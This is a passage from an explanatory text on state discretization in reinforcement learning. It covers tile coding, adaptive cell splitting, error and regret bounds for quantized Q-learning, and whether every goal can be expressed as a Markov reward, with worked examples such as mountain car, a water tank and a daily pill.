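Here $m$ is the number of grids and $c_j(s)$ is the tile of grid $j$ that contains state $s$. After a step, the program computes the Q-learning error $\delta$ (the bracketed term in the earlier update rule) and adds $\frac{\alpha}{m}\delta$ to each of the $m$ weights it used.

Mountain car, a standard test problem, has just two state variables. A car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to climb the right-hand hill directly, so it must first back up the left-hand side to gain speed. In a common version, position $x$ runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and velocity $v$ from −0.07 to 0.07. The goal is at 0.5, and every step before it costs −1. The action $a$ is −1, 0 or 1, for left, no engine or right:

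$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,a_t - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}$$

Take two grids whose tiles are 0.45 wide in position and 0.035 in velocity. Grid A starts at the lowest position and velocity and has 4 × 4 tiles. Grid B starts half a tile lower in both variables, at −1.425 and −0.0875, and needs 5 × 5 tiles to cover the range. For a car at position −0.32 with velocity 0.04, the tile numbers are:

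$$\text{A: } \left\lfloor \tfrac{-0.32+1.2}{0.45} \right\rfloor = 1, \;\; \left\lfloor \tfrac{0.04+0.07}{0.035} \right\rfloor = 3 \qquad \text{B: } \left\lfloor \tfrac{-0.32+1.425}{0.45} \right\rfloor = 2, \;\; \left\lfloor \tfrac{0.04+0.0875}{0.035} \right\rfloor = 3$$

Suppose that, partway through learning, the weights for driving right are −26 in tile A(1,3) and −24 in tile B(2,3). Their sum is −50, an estimate of 50 more steps to the goal. The car drives right and reaches position −0.280 with velocity 0.0396. It has crossed into tile A(2,3), whose weight is −19, but is still in B(2,3), so the new estimate is −43. If right is also the best action there, the error with no discounting is

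$$\delta = -1 + (-43) - (-50) = 6$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, each of the two weights rises by 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. They become −24.5 and −22.5, and the estimate for the original state improves from −50 to −47. Other cars benefit according to how many tiles they share with it:

| Position, velocity | Tile in grid A | Tile in grid B | Change in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.32, 0.04 (the car just updated) | (1,3) | (2,3) | +3 |
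| −0.40, 0.045 | (1,3) | (2,3) | +3 |
| −0.25, 0.04 | (2,3) | (2,3) | +1.5 |
| −0.32, 0.03 | (1,2) | (2,3) | +1.5 |
| −0.60, −0.02 | (1,1) | (1,1) | 0 |

Together, the two grids divide the plane into 64 distinguishable pieces but need only 16 + 25 = 41 weights for each action. As a result, the 64 values can't all vary independently.

The fourth row shows when this sharing hurts. By the equations above, a car at −0.32 with velocity 0.04 can just reach the top by driving right, but one with velocity 0.03 can't and has to roll back for another run. The slower car's true value is much lower, yet its estimate went up because the two cars share a tile. More experience with the slower car would push the shared weight back down, and the other weights would have to make up the difference. Smaller tiles reduce such errors but also reduce useful sharing. The designer still has to choose the tile widths,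 the number of grids and the shifts between them.

### Interpolation between grid points

Values in a tile-coded table still jump at tile edges. Interpolation avoids this by storing values at the grid points and taking a weighted average in between. Suppose the designer of the tank keeps values every 5 °C, and the entries for switching the heater on are −0.30 at 40 °C and −0.20 at 45 °C. Water at 42.4 °C is 48% of the way from one to the other, so its value is

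$$0.52 \times (-0.30) + 0.48 \times (-0.20) = -0.252$$

An update then changes both entries in proportion to the same weights. With two variables, the average is taken over the four corners of a rectangle. With four variables, as in pole balancing, each estimate would need 16 corners, although schemes based on triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents use fewer.

Averaging the values of nearby grid points suits the tank, where a small change in temperature changes the value only slightly. It works less well for mountain car, where two neighboring grid points can lie on opposite sides of the boundary between reaching the top and rolling back. The average then assigns a moderate value to the states in between, which is wrong for all of them.

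The stored points don't have to form a grid. *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* builds its estimates by averaging over the states and actions the learner has visited, using a *kernel*, a function that gives nearby points more influence than distant ones. Instead of choosing cells, the designer chooses how quickly that influence fades with distance, which has much the same effect as choosing cell width.

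### Splitting cells during learning

Adaptive methods start with a few large cells and divide them where the learner's experience suggests more detail is needed. A program can keep separate statistics for each half of a cell and split the cell if the halves differ enough. It may compare the halves' values or their best actions, and the two tests can produce quite different cells.

When the tank has one decision left, it follows from the formulas for temperature and reward that heating is best if the water is below about 59.9 °C, and leaving the heater off is best otherwise. A cell from 50 to 70 °C contains both cases, so a test of best actions would split it, and a boundary at 60 °C would be almost perfect. That test would not split a cell from 20 to 40 °C, because heating is best throughout. A test of values would split it, because the value of heating is −1.11 at 20 °C and −0.54 at 40 °C.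 The extra detail makes no difference to the final decision, but it may affect earlier ones because Q-learning passes the values back to earlier steps.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a version of Q-learning that divides states and actions together and decides when to split by counting visits. Each cell is a ball in the combined space, with an estimated value. The procedure at each step is:

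1. Find the balls that contain the current state with at least one action.
2. Select the one with the highest estimated value, and take an action from it.
3. Update that ball's value from the result.
4. If the program has selected the ball and its ancestors often enough, split the ball into smaller ones.

The cells therefore become finer around states the learner often reaches and actions that look promising, and stay coarse elsewhere. The method assumes that the true values are *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that two values never differ by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between their points. The tank's values change gradually enough to fit this assumption, but mountain car's values drop suddenly between states from which the car reaches the top and states from which it rolls back.

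Adaptive splitting also has practical drawbacks. If the program decides whether to split a cell after too few visits, it may split because of noise, and each half then has less data to learn from. If it waits for more visits, the learner works with a poor description of the state for longer. A program that tests one variable at a time can miss a difference that appears only when two variables change together. No test can split a cell along a variable that the designer left out of the state.

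### Neural networks instead of cells

Tile coding can be described as a list of features, one for each tile, that equal 1 when the state is in the tile and 0 otherwise. The learner adjusts only the weights on them. A neural network takes the raw measurements as input and learns the features as well. With all its adjustable numbers written as $\theta$, the Q-learning update becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta) - Q(s,a;\theta)\,\right]\nabla_\theta\, Q(s,a;\theta)$$

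The final factor gives the direction to change $\theta$ to raise the estimate. All states share the same $\theta$, so one update changes estimates across much of the state space.

*Adaptive hybrid coupling with operator inference, the overlapping Schwarz alternating method* (2026) explains that it uses a network because its state has far too many dimensions for a grid. The learner decides which mathematical model to use in each part of a physics simulation, and it builds its state from the evolving numerical solution. A table would have no estimate for a state the learner had never visited, but a network varies smoothly, so it can often give a reasonable estimate for a state that resembles those in training.

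With a network, the designer doesn't have to choose boundaries between states, and the number of adjustable values needn't multiply with each new variable. The designer still has to choose the variables and, as Schäfer and colleagues' helicopter showed, their units. Learning can also be less reliable, because correcting a network's estimate for one state can spoil its estimates for others, whereas correcting one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged.

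In the course report on pole balancing, the author replaced the table's 324 entries (162 cells times two actions) with a network of about 2,500 weights that took the cell as its input. The network never learned to balance the pole for longer than 88 seconds. It did learn the values in the finished table when the author trained it on them, so it could represent a good policy, but the learning process didn't find one. This is weak evidence about networks in general, because it comes from a student project with an unusual network, and the author admitted to not finding good settings.

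### Where quantization remains

Some recent learners still divide the state into cells. The blood-pressure program from 2026 uses 360 cells. The hashing program from 2025 groups states into buckets and avoids neural networks so that its designers can prove how much experience it needs. The proof holds if the states within a bucket behave similarly enough.

Actions are often divided into cells too. Q-learning takes a maximum over a list of actions, but a continuous voltage or joint force has no such list, so its range is usually divided into bins. A robot with six joints and three bins for each has 3⁶ = 729 combined actions. *Decoupled* Q-learning gives each joint its own values and combines them, so the network needs only 18 outputs.

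Very few action bins can be enough. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) cites 2021 work by Seyde and colleagues, who noticed that trained controllers often push to the limits of their range. Controllers with only two settings per joint did about as well on simulated walking and running. Control theory partly explains this, since the fastest way to reach a target is often full power one way and then full power the other. SGQN therefore starts with coarse bins and adds finer ones where the learned values suggest they would help. Adaptive tile coding applies the same idea to states, putting detail where values change fastest. The number of bins a task needs also depends on the reward. For example, a controller limited to −24 V and 24 V could not reproduce the gentle control that Schäfer and colleagues got by penalizing voltage swings.

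Bins can also represent the values themselves. Instead of outputting a single number, a network can assign probabilities to a row of bins, as a classifier does. Suppose there are bins at −50 and −45 and the target value is −47. Training then aims for a probability of 0.4 on the first bin and 0.6 on the second, because 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × (−45) = −47, so the target isn't rounded to the nearest bin. One advantage is that an unusually large target changes the probabilities without producing an equally large correction to the network. But the designer has to choose a range that covers all plausible values.

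DreamerV3, a program that Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2025, predicts values in this way and also uses learned discrete codes. A network compresses each image or set of measurements into a list of categories, and the program learns to predict how the categories will change. With 32 categories of 32 classes each, there are about 10⁴⁸ possible codes, too many for a table with a row for each. Other networks take the code as input instead, and what they learn from one code can carry over to similar ones. Training adjusts the codes so that the program can use them to reconstruct the observations and to predict rewards and later codes. Unlike the 162 cells for the pole, the codes have no list of boundaries that a person could check.

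## How fine should the cells be, and what does merging states cost?

Wide cells make the learner treat different situations as the same, while narrow cells require more data. A designer can estimate both effects at least roughly. The effect of wide cells is easiest to see by looking at a single cell.

### One cell of a water tank

A simplified example is a hot-water tank that loses no heat while the heater is on. The cell is 5 °C wide, and each time step heats the water by only 0.2 °C, which would take about seven seconds with Khan and colleagues' heater. Water at the bottom of the cell needs 25 steps of heating to enter the next one. Entering it earns a reward of 1, which the learner collects at its first decision there, and the discount factor is 0.95. Water $j$ steps from the next cell is therefore worth $0.95^j$, which ranges from 0.28 at the bottom of the cell to 0.95 at the top.

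A table has one row for the whole cell. If the learner keeps the heater on, it visits each of the 25 temperatures equally often, and one step in 25 takes it into the next cell. The table therefore describes the cell as a place that the water leaves with probability 0.04 at every step, whatever its temperature. The value $V$ of the cell in this merged model satisfies

$$V = 0.95\,(0.04 \times 1 + 0.96\,V), \qquad V = \frac{0.038}{0.088} = 0.43$$

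Every temperature in the cell gets the value 0.43, although the true values average 0.55. In the merged model, the water always has 25 steps to go on average, even after 24 steps of heating. In the real tank, the average over the cell is 13 steps.

Like the 2 °C intervals described earlier, this cell lacks the Markov property. Kara, Saldi and Yüksel (2021) explain in *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* that a cell gives only partial information about the true state, so the sequence of cells is usually not Markov even when the underlying process is. They therefore analyse a quantized problem as a partially observable one, treating the quantizer as a poor sensor.

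The value of the cell also depends on how the learner explores. Suppose that switching the heater off cools the water by 0.2 °C, except at the bottom of the cell, where the temperature stays the same. A learner starts each attempt at the bottom and tosses a coin at every step to choose on or off, so the water is usually in the lower part of the cell's temperature range. Only one in 325 heating steps starts from the top temperature, which lowers the estimated chance of leaving from 1/25 to 1/325. The value of the cell falls from 0.43 to 0.055, although the effect of heating hasn't changed and the best policy is still to heat all the time.

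### A bound on the error

A general bound needs four assumptions:

1. Within a cell, the true value $Q^*(s,a)$ of each action changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.
2. No two states in the same cell are further apart than $d$.
3. Rewards are bounded, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1.
4. The learner explores in a fixed way and has converged, so each state $x$ in a cell has a fixed weight $w(x)$, its share of the visits to that cell.

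Write $\hat Q(c,a)$ for the table's final entry for cell $c$, and $c'$ for the cell that contains the next state $x'$. The entry is a weighted average over the states in the cell:

$$\hat Q(c,a) = \sum_{x \in c} w(x)\left[\,r(x,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\max_{a'} \hat Q(c',a')\right]$$

The true values satisfy the same kind of equation without the averaging:

$$Q^*(x,a) = r(x,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\max_{a'} Q^*(x',a')$$

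Pick any state $s$ in the cell. Using the second equation to replace $r(x,a)$ in the first, and then subtracting $Q^*(s,a)$, gives

$$\hat Q(c,a) - Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{x \in c} w(x)\left[Q^*(x,a) - Q^*(s,a)\right] + \gamma \sum_{x \in c} w(x)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} \hat Q(c',a') - \max_{a'} Q^*(x',a')\right]$$

The first sum is an average of differences between states in the same cell, so its size is at most $Ld$. For the second, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error anywhere in the table. If no entry is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the maximum over actions can't be off by more than $\varepsilon$ either, so the second term is at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. The largest error therefore obeys

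$$\varepsilon \le Ld + \gamma\varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \le \frac{Ld}{1-\gamma}$$

The division by $1-\gamma$ is there because Q-learning passes errors back from one cell to another along with the values. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies $Ld$ by 20 when $\gamma = 0.95$ and by 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

The learner then takes the action with the highest entry. Each entry may be off by $\varepsilon$, so the chosen action may be up to $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. This can happen at every step, which limits the total loss to

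$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{2Ld}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Kara and colleagues prove bounds of the same form, but they start from the rewards and transitions, since nobody knows $Q^*$ in advance. If the reward changes by at most $\alpha_c$ per unit of distance, and the probability distributions of the next state lie at most $\alpha_T$ times as far apart as the states they start from, then

$$L = \frac{\alpha_c}{1-\gamma\alpha_T}$$

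This works only if $\gamma\alpha_T$ is below 1. In a system where small differences double at every step, $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.5. Mountain car violates the first assumption because its value drops suddenly in places.

The bound can also be very loose. In the tank, the true value changes by at most 0.24 per degree, so the bound for the 5 °C cell is 0.24 × 5 / 0.05 = 24. No value in the problem exceeds 1, and the largest actual error is 0.95 − 0.43 = 0.52. The formula is more useful for understanding how the error scales than for choosing a number of cells. If we split the cell into five 1 °C cells, the merged values become 0.31, 0.39, 0.50, 0.63 and 0.79, and the largest error falls to 0.16.

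### When a wrong value leads to a wrong action

Heating is the best action everywhere in the tank's cell, so the value of 0.43 does no harm until the learner has an alternative. Suppose it can stop at any time for a reward of 0.6. Near the top of the cell, heating is worth up to 0.95, but the table values it below 0.6, so the learner stops. If the reward for stopping is 0.35, the learner makes the opposite mistake and keeps heating at the bottom of the cell, where heating is worth only 0.28.

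State aliasing does more damage when the states in one cell require opposite actions. Barto and colleagues put a cell boundary exactly where the pole is upright. Without it, one cell would cover every angle from 1° left to 1° right, even though the pole needs a push in the direction it leans. If the correct push has a value of −10 and the wrong one −30, and the pole leans each way equally often, the table holds −20 for both pushes and the learner has no basis for choosing between them. If the pole leans right on 70% of visits, the entries are −16 for right and −24 for left. The learner then pushes right every time, which is wrong on the other 30%.

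The agent's pushes also change how often the pole leans each way. Pushing the cart right tips the pole left, so left-leaning visits become more common and the agent may switch to preferring a left push. More data doesn't help, because the entries are already accurate averages. Pushing at random can even beat always pushing the same way, because a random push is correct half the time whichever way the pole leans.

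Some merging is harmless. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, classified ways of merging by what the merged states have in common. Four of their classes matter here:

| What all states in a cell share | Does Q-learning still find the best policy? |
|---|---|
| For every action, the reward and the probability of moving to each cell | Yes |
| The true value of every action | Yes |
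| A best action and its true value | Yes, if exploration is fixed |
| A best action only | Not always |

Only the condition in the top row ensures that the merged process is Markov. The second row shows that a designer can give up the Markov property and still get the right policy. When the states in each cell have the same true values, the first sum in the derivation above is zero, so the error is zero whatever the weights. In the third row, merging distorts the values of the inferior actions, but their averages can't exceed the value of the best action.

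The tank's cell belongs in the last row, and merging its states can cause a wrong choice in a different state. For example, the learner might have an earlier choice between 0.6 now and a supply of water near the top of the cell, worth almost 0.95. If most visits to the cell still start from the bottom, the table's value for that water is about 0.43, so the learner takes the 0.6. An adaptive method that compares only best actions would not split the cell, and the mistake would remain.

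### The price of narrower cells

A grid with $k$ intervals on each of $n$ variables has $k^n$ cells. With ten intervals per variable, the grid has 100 cells for two variables, 10,000 for four and a trillion for twelve. Richard Bellman, who developed much of the mathematics behind Markov decision processes, called this growth the *curse of dimensionality*. Halving the width of every interval halves the error bound but multiplies the number of cells by $2^n$, which is 4,096 for twelve variables.

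Barreto, Precup and Pineau (2014), in *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried tile coding on a problem of this size, keeping a simulated helicopter hovering near a fixed point. The simulation used a model built from real flight data, with twelve variables describing the helicopter's position, its orientation and how fast each is changing. The learner used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action it takes next instead of the highest value available. It had 24 tilings with four intervals per variable, which gives $4^{12}$ = 16.8 million tiles in each tiling. Four settings for each of the four controls gave 256 actions, so even with such coarse intervals, a complete table would hold about 103 billion weights.

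The competing method used 500 representative states. It placed them by running *k*-means on the first 50,000 recorded steps, and it estimated values elsewhere by averaging over nearby representatives. Once both learners had levelled off, after about 70,000 episodes, this method kept the helicopter in the air for about 2.25 times as many steps as SARSA. Barreto and colleagues had tuned most of SARSA's settings beforehand and chosen the control settings to suit it, so the comparison doesn't seem biased against tile coding. But the method with 500 states also built a model of the transitions and planned with it, which may account for much of the gap.

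The result is still evidence that a problem with twelve variables doesn't always need billions of numbers. The count $k^n$ covers every combination of values, but an episode ended as soon as the helicopter left the hovering range, so most combinations never occurred. Barreto and colleagues found something similar in an eight-variable task, balancing three poles at once. Their program added a representative state whenever it met a situation far from all the existing ones, and the number of these states rose quickly at first and then began to level off.

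### Balancing width against data

*Regret* is the total reward a learner loses while learning, compared with the best policy. It measures both costs in the same unit. *A Tractable Algorithm For Finite-Horizon Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Gampa, Kondamudi and Lakshmanan, 2019) analyses regret for a single state variable between 0 and 1, divided into $k$ equal intervals.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, cell width costs about $1/k$ per step, or $T/k$ over $T$ steps. Each cell gets about $T/k$ visits, and an average over that many visits has an error of about $\sqrt{k/T}$. Over $T$ steps this second cost adds up to $\sqrt{kT}$. For a million steps:

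| Intervals | Loss from cell width | Loss from limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |

The two losses are equal when

$$\frac{T}{k} = \sqrt{kT}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = T^{1/3} \quad \text{and the regret grows as } T^{2/3}$$

The average loss per step then shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many steps. The right number of cells also grows with how long the learner will run, so a grid that suits a thousand steps is too coarse for a million.

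Gampa and colleagues prove the upper bound for a learner that knows the reward function and has unbiased estimates of the transitions, meaning estimates that match an even average over each cell. The coin-tossing learner in the tank would break this condition badly, and few learners spread their visits evenly.

They also give a matching lower bound for learners that discretize the state. They construct a problem where one action is best in the left half of every interval and another in the right half. Any action the learner picks for an interval is wrong in one of the halves, which causes a loss of order $T/k$. A small $k$ makes this loss large, while a large $k$ makes learning slow, so no choice of $k$ brings the total loss below order $T^{2/3}$. They build the problem around the grid, so the bound is a worst case for a fixed grid and doesn't cover a learner that moves its boundaries later.

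In practice, cell boundaries may fall in better places. In one of the paper's test problems, the state runs from 0 to 5π and the best action changes at every multiple of π. If the range were divided into five equal intervals, the boundaries would match those changes exactly and cell width would cause no loss. With six equal intervals, four would contain a change.

More variables make the exponent much worse. For $n$ variables, Gampa and colleagues state an upper bound of

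$$T^{\,2n/(2n+1)}$$

With twelve variables that is $T^{24/25}$. If regret really grew at this rate, cutting the average loss to a tenth would take $10^{25}$ times as many steps. Balancing only the two losses in the table gives a factor of $10^{14}$, which is also impractical.

### What adaptive splitting gains

Splitting only the cells where the best action changes can greatly reduce the number of cells, depending on the problem. Suppose the best action changes at a single temperature, and the designer wants a cell boundary within 1/1,024 of the range from it. A uniform grid needs 1,024 cells. A program that repeatedly halves only the cell containing the change needs ten splits, which produce 11 cells.

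With two variables and a straight vertical boundary, the same precision takes about a million cells on a uniform grid and about 3,000 with splitting, which needs small cells along the whole line. A boundary in $n$ variables has $n-1$ dimensions, so splitting only along it lowers the exponent in the cell count from $n$ to about $n-1$. That helps far more with two variables than with twelve. Splitting reduces the count further if the learner visits only a small part of the space, as with the hovering helicopter. If the best action changes everywhere, as in the lower-bound problem, the program has to split everywhere and needs as many cells as the uniform grid.

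These counts leave out the visits the program needs to learn where to split. Biçer, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning*, add that the final partition is not generally the best one for its number of cells, because each split improves one region without optimizing the whole partition.

### Guarantees for quantized Q-learning

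The standard convergence proof for Q-learning assumes a Markov state, so it doesn't cover a table of cells. Kara and colleagues prove that Q-learning converges on such a table too. They require a fixed exploration policy whose visits settle into a stable long-run pattern, along with the usual conditions on repeated trials and a shrinking learning rate. The table entries then converge to the exact solution of the merged model, where the states in each cell are weighted by how often the policy visits them in the long run.

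The quality of that solution depends on how smooth the problem is. If rewards are bounded and both rewards and transitions change continuously, the loss goes to zero as the cells shrink, but the proof gives no rate. Stronger assumptions give explicit bounds. One bound replaces the largest cell diameter with the average distance between states in the same cell, weighted by how often the process might visit each cell. A wide cell therefore adds little to this bound if no policy visits it often.

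Averages are essential when a variable has no upper limit, such as the length of a queue. Any finite set of cells must then include one that is infinitely wide, and a bound based on the largest diameter says nothing. Biçer and colleagues assume that the state tends to drift back from extreme values. They use a uniform grid for the middle range and a single overflow cell for the rest. With $M$ cells and $n$ variables, the error bound shrinks in proportion to

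$$M^{-\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)}$$

The exponent $m > 1$ describes how rare extreme values are, in the sense that the average of the state's size raised to the power $m$ stays bounded. For $m = 2$, halving the bound takes four times as many cells with one variable and 256 times as many with four.

Biçer and colleagues also point out that a planner with known transitions can choose a single point to represent each cell, and that the best choice is the median of the states visited there. A learner doesn't have this choice, because its exploration determines how much each state in the cell counts. This difference matters most in the overflow cell, where the states may be very far apart.

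All these guarantees apply in the limit, as every cell is visited infinitely often. They don't specify how many steps are enough, and they assume that exploration never changes. Many programs explore less as they improve, which shifts the weights during training. The coin-tossing example shows how much that can change a value.

### Shorter time steps

In the tank, deciding more often makes the merged model worse, even though a designer might do it to improve control. In the table, the 5 °C cell stays fixed while the heating per step varies. The discount factor is adjusted so that a given amount of heating always reduces the weight on later rewards by the same proportion. Every attempt starts at the bottom of the cell.

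| Heating per step | Steps to cross the cell | True values | Merged value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2.5 °C | 2 | 0.28 to 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 1 °C | 5 | 0.28 to 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 °C | 25 | 0.28 to 0.95 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 °C | 50 | 0.28 to 0.97 | 0.43 |

When one step crosses the whole cell, the merged model is exact. As the steps get shorter, the true values within the cell spread out because the learner makes decisions closer to the boundary, but the table still stores only one value for all of it.

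Short time steps create a related problem in systems with random noise. *Reinforcement Learning for Discounted and Ergodic Control of Diffusion Processes* (Bayraktar, Kara and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantees for quantized Q-learning to systems that change continuously under noise and that the learner observes every $h$ units of time. Over a short step, noise spreads the state by only about $\sqrt{h}$, so two starting points in the same cell lead to clearly different next states. Over a longer step, noise would make those next states harder to tell apart. The error bound multiplies the difference between two starting points by $1/\sqrt{h}$, so a step a quarter as long doubles that term. A shorter step also moves the discount factor per step closer to 1, which raises the bound further.

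Bayraktar and colleagues prove that short enough steps and enough cells bring the learned policy as close as desired to the best one. Their explicit convergence rate for several variables is probably too optimistic, because the proof bounds a cell's width by its volume, and the two are equal only in one dimension.

Shorter time steps do help when the learner receives the exact state instead of a cell. In *Discretization Error from Regularized Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time Stochastic Control*, Pham, Zhang and Zhu (2026) study such learners, giving them a small extra reward for choosing actions at random. For a fixed amount of randomness, the error from the time step shrinks almost in proportion to $h$. The error shrinks more slowly if the randomness is also reduced toward zero. With one control variable and the best schedule for reducing the randomness, the bound on the total error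 shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{h}$, so a step a quarter as long roughly halves the bound.

A designer who shortens the steps of a table-based learner therefore has to narrow its cells too. In the tank, steps of 0.2 °C need cells of 0.2 °C to make every value exact, which replaces the one wide cell with 25 rows. The designer can instead keep the wide cell and hold each action until the water has had time to cross it, but the heater may then overshoot by almost 5 °C.

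## Can every goal be written as a reward?

After choosing the states, the designer still has to express the goal as a number for each step. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that this is always possible. Richard Sutton, who co-developed the 1983 pole-balancing learner, stated this assumption as the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates it to 2004.

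Even if a suitable reward exists, as the hypothesis says, a designer may not be able to find it. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any policy that picks one definite action in each state, some reward makes that policy optimal. One such reward is 1 whenever the learner takes the action that the policy would take, and 0 otherwise. But to write this reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, which makes learning unnecessary.

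### Three ways to define a task

To test the hypothesis, we need a definition of a task that isn't itself a reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer who has a task in mind and a learner who receives only rewards. They define the designer's task in three ways:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every acceptable policy must have a higher return than every unacceptable one. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie for the highest return.
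- **An ordering of policies.** The designer may call some policies excellent, some tolerable and some terrible, and doesn't have to rank every pair.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. The designer might want the learner to reach the goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within 20.

A reward expresses a task if the returns it produces match the task's requirements. The size of a single reward has no meaning by itself. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the wording of a sentence and the ordering of policies to its meaning. Doubling every reward keeps the policies in the same order, so it changes the wording but not the meaning.

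Abel and colleagues considered only *Markov rewards*, which depend on the current state and action, and sometimes on the next state, but not on anything earlier. For each of the three definitions, they found a task that no Markov reward can express.

### A pill once a day

Their example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. Taking a pill once a day, either in the morning or in the evening, has the same structure. The state is the time of day, and the actions are to take the pill or skip it.

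Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the rewards for taking and skipping the pill in the morning, and $e_1$ and $e_0$ the rewards for doing so in the evening. Whatever numbers the designer picks,

$$(m_1 + e_0) + (m_0 + e_1) = (m_1 + e_1) + (m_0 + e_0)$$

The left side adds up the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds up those of the two unacceptable ones, the double dose and no pill. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, but the two sides are always equal. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks the evening rewards on both sides by the same factor.

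The designer could settle for one acceptable policy and give 1 for taking the pill in the morning and 1 for skipping it in the evening:

| Morning | Evening | Acceptable? | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | Skip | Yes | 2 |
| Take | Take | No | 1 |
| Skip | Skip | No | 1 |
| Skip | Take | Yes | 0 |

The best policy is now a good one, but a double dose ranks above a single pill in the evening. This ranking does no harm if training always finds the best policy. Skalse and Abate argue that in complex problems it usually doesn't, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

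Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and such sets became more common as their policies differed more from one another. But people's goals aren't random sets of policies, so these results don't measure how often a designer would have a goal that no reward matches.

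### Finding a reward when one exists

When the strict version of such a task does have a reward, Abel and colleagues can find it with linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities:

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less. Multiplying these counts by the unknown rewards and adding up gives the policy's return.
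2. Do the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in just one state.
3. Require the acceptable policies to have equal returns, and each of the others to fall short by at least $\varepsilon$.
4. Keeping the rewards within a fixed range, make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If it is positive, these rewards express the task. If not, no Markov reward does.

In the pill example without discounting, morning-only beats the double dose by at least $\varepsilon$ if $e_0 - e_1 \ge \varepsilon$, and it beats no pill by at least $\varepsilon$ if $m_1 - m_0 \ge \varepsilon$. For morning-only and evening-only to tie, $m_1 - m_0$ must equal $e_1 - e_0$. But $m_1 - m_0$ is at least $\varepsilon$ and $e_1 - e_0$ is at most $-\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ can't be positive. If morning-only is the sole acceptable policy, the tie is no longer required, and with rewards between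 0 and 1 the method gives the rewards in the table above.

Step 2 greatly reduces the number of policies to check. Ten states with two actions each allow 1,024 policies, but an acceptable policy has only ten neighbours that differ from it in one state. Checking these neighbours is enough because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved one state at a time. The sequence of improvements from an unacceptable policy to the optimum must include one of these neighbours, so the unacceptable policy can't be better than that neighbour.

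The method was also tested on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the learner had a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The two acceptable policies were very cautious and, next to the fire, chose moves that could not end in it. With the constructed reward, Q-learning quickly found one of these policies, which is unsurprising because the reward already contained the designer's knowledge of good policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

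The main limitation is that the designer has to supply the transition probabilities and a list of acceptable policies, and in most applications neither is available. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward working in both, so a reward built for a simulator may not express the same task on the real machine.

### Which preferences fit a reward

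Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They start from preferences between *histories*, meaning everything the learner has observed and done, and between lotteries that produce different histories with given probabilities. The first four of their conditions come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

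| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better. |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. |

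If a preference meets all four, there is a utility $u(h)$ for every history $h$, and the better of two lotteries is the one with the higher expected utility. A reward then follows directly. Each step $t$ earns the change in utility that it causes:

$$r = u(h \text{ followed by } t) - u(h)$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. But each of them depends on everything that has happened so far. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let $t$ be a first step and A and B two ways of continuing after it. In terms of utilities, the condition is

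$$u(t \text{ then } A) - u(t \text{ then } B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the first step. The first step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse it.

A person will go to a concert if a coin lands heads and stay at home if it lands tails. They must queue for an hour before one of the two, so the chance of queuing is 50% whichever one it is. If $\gamma(t) = 1$ for the queue, the condition requires them to be indifferent between queuing before the concert and queuing before staying at home, however much better the concert is.

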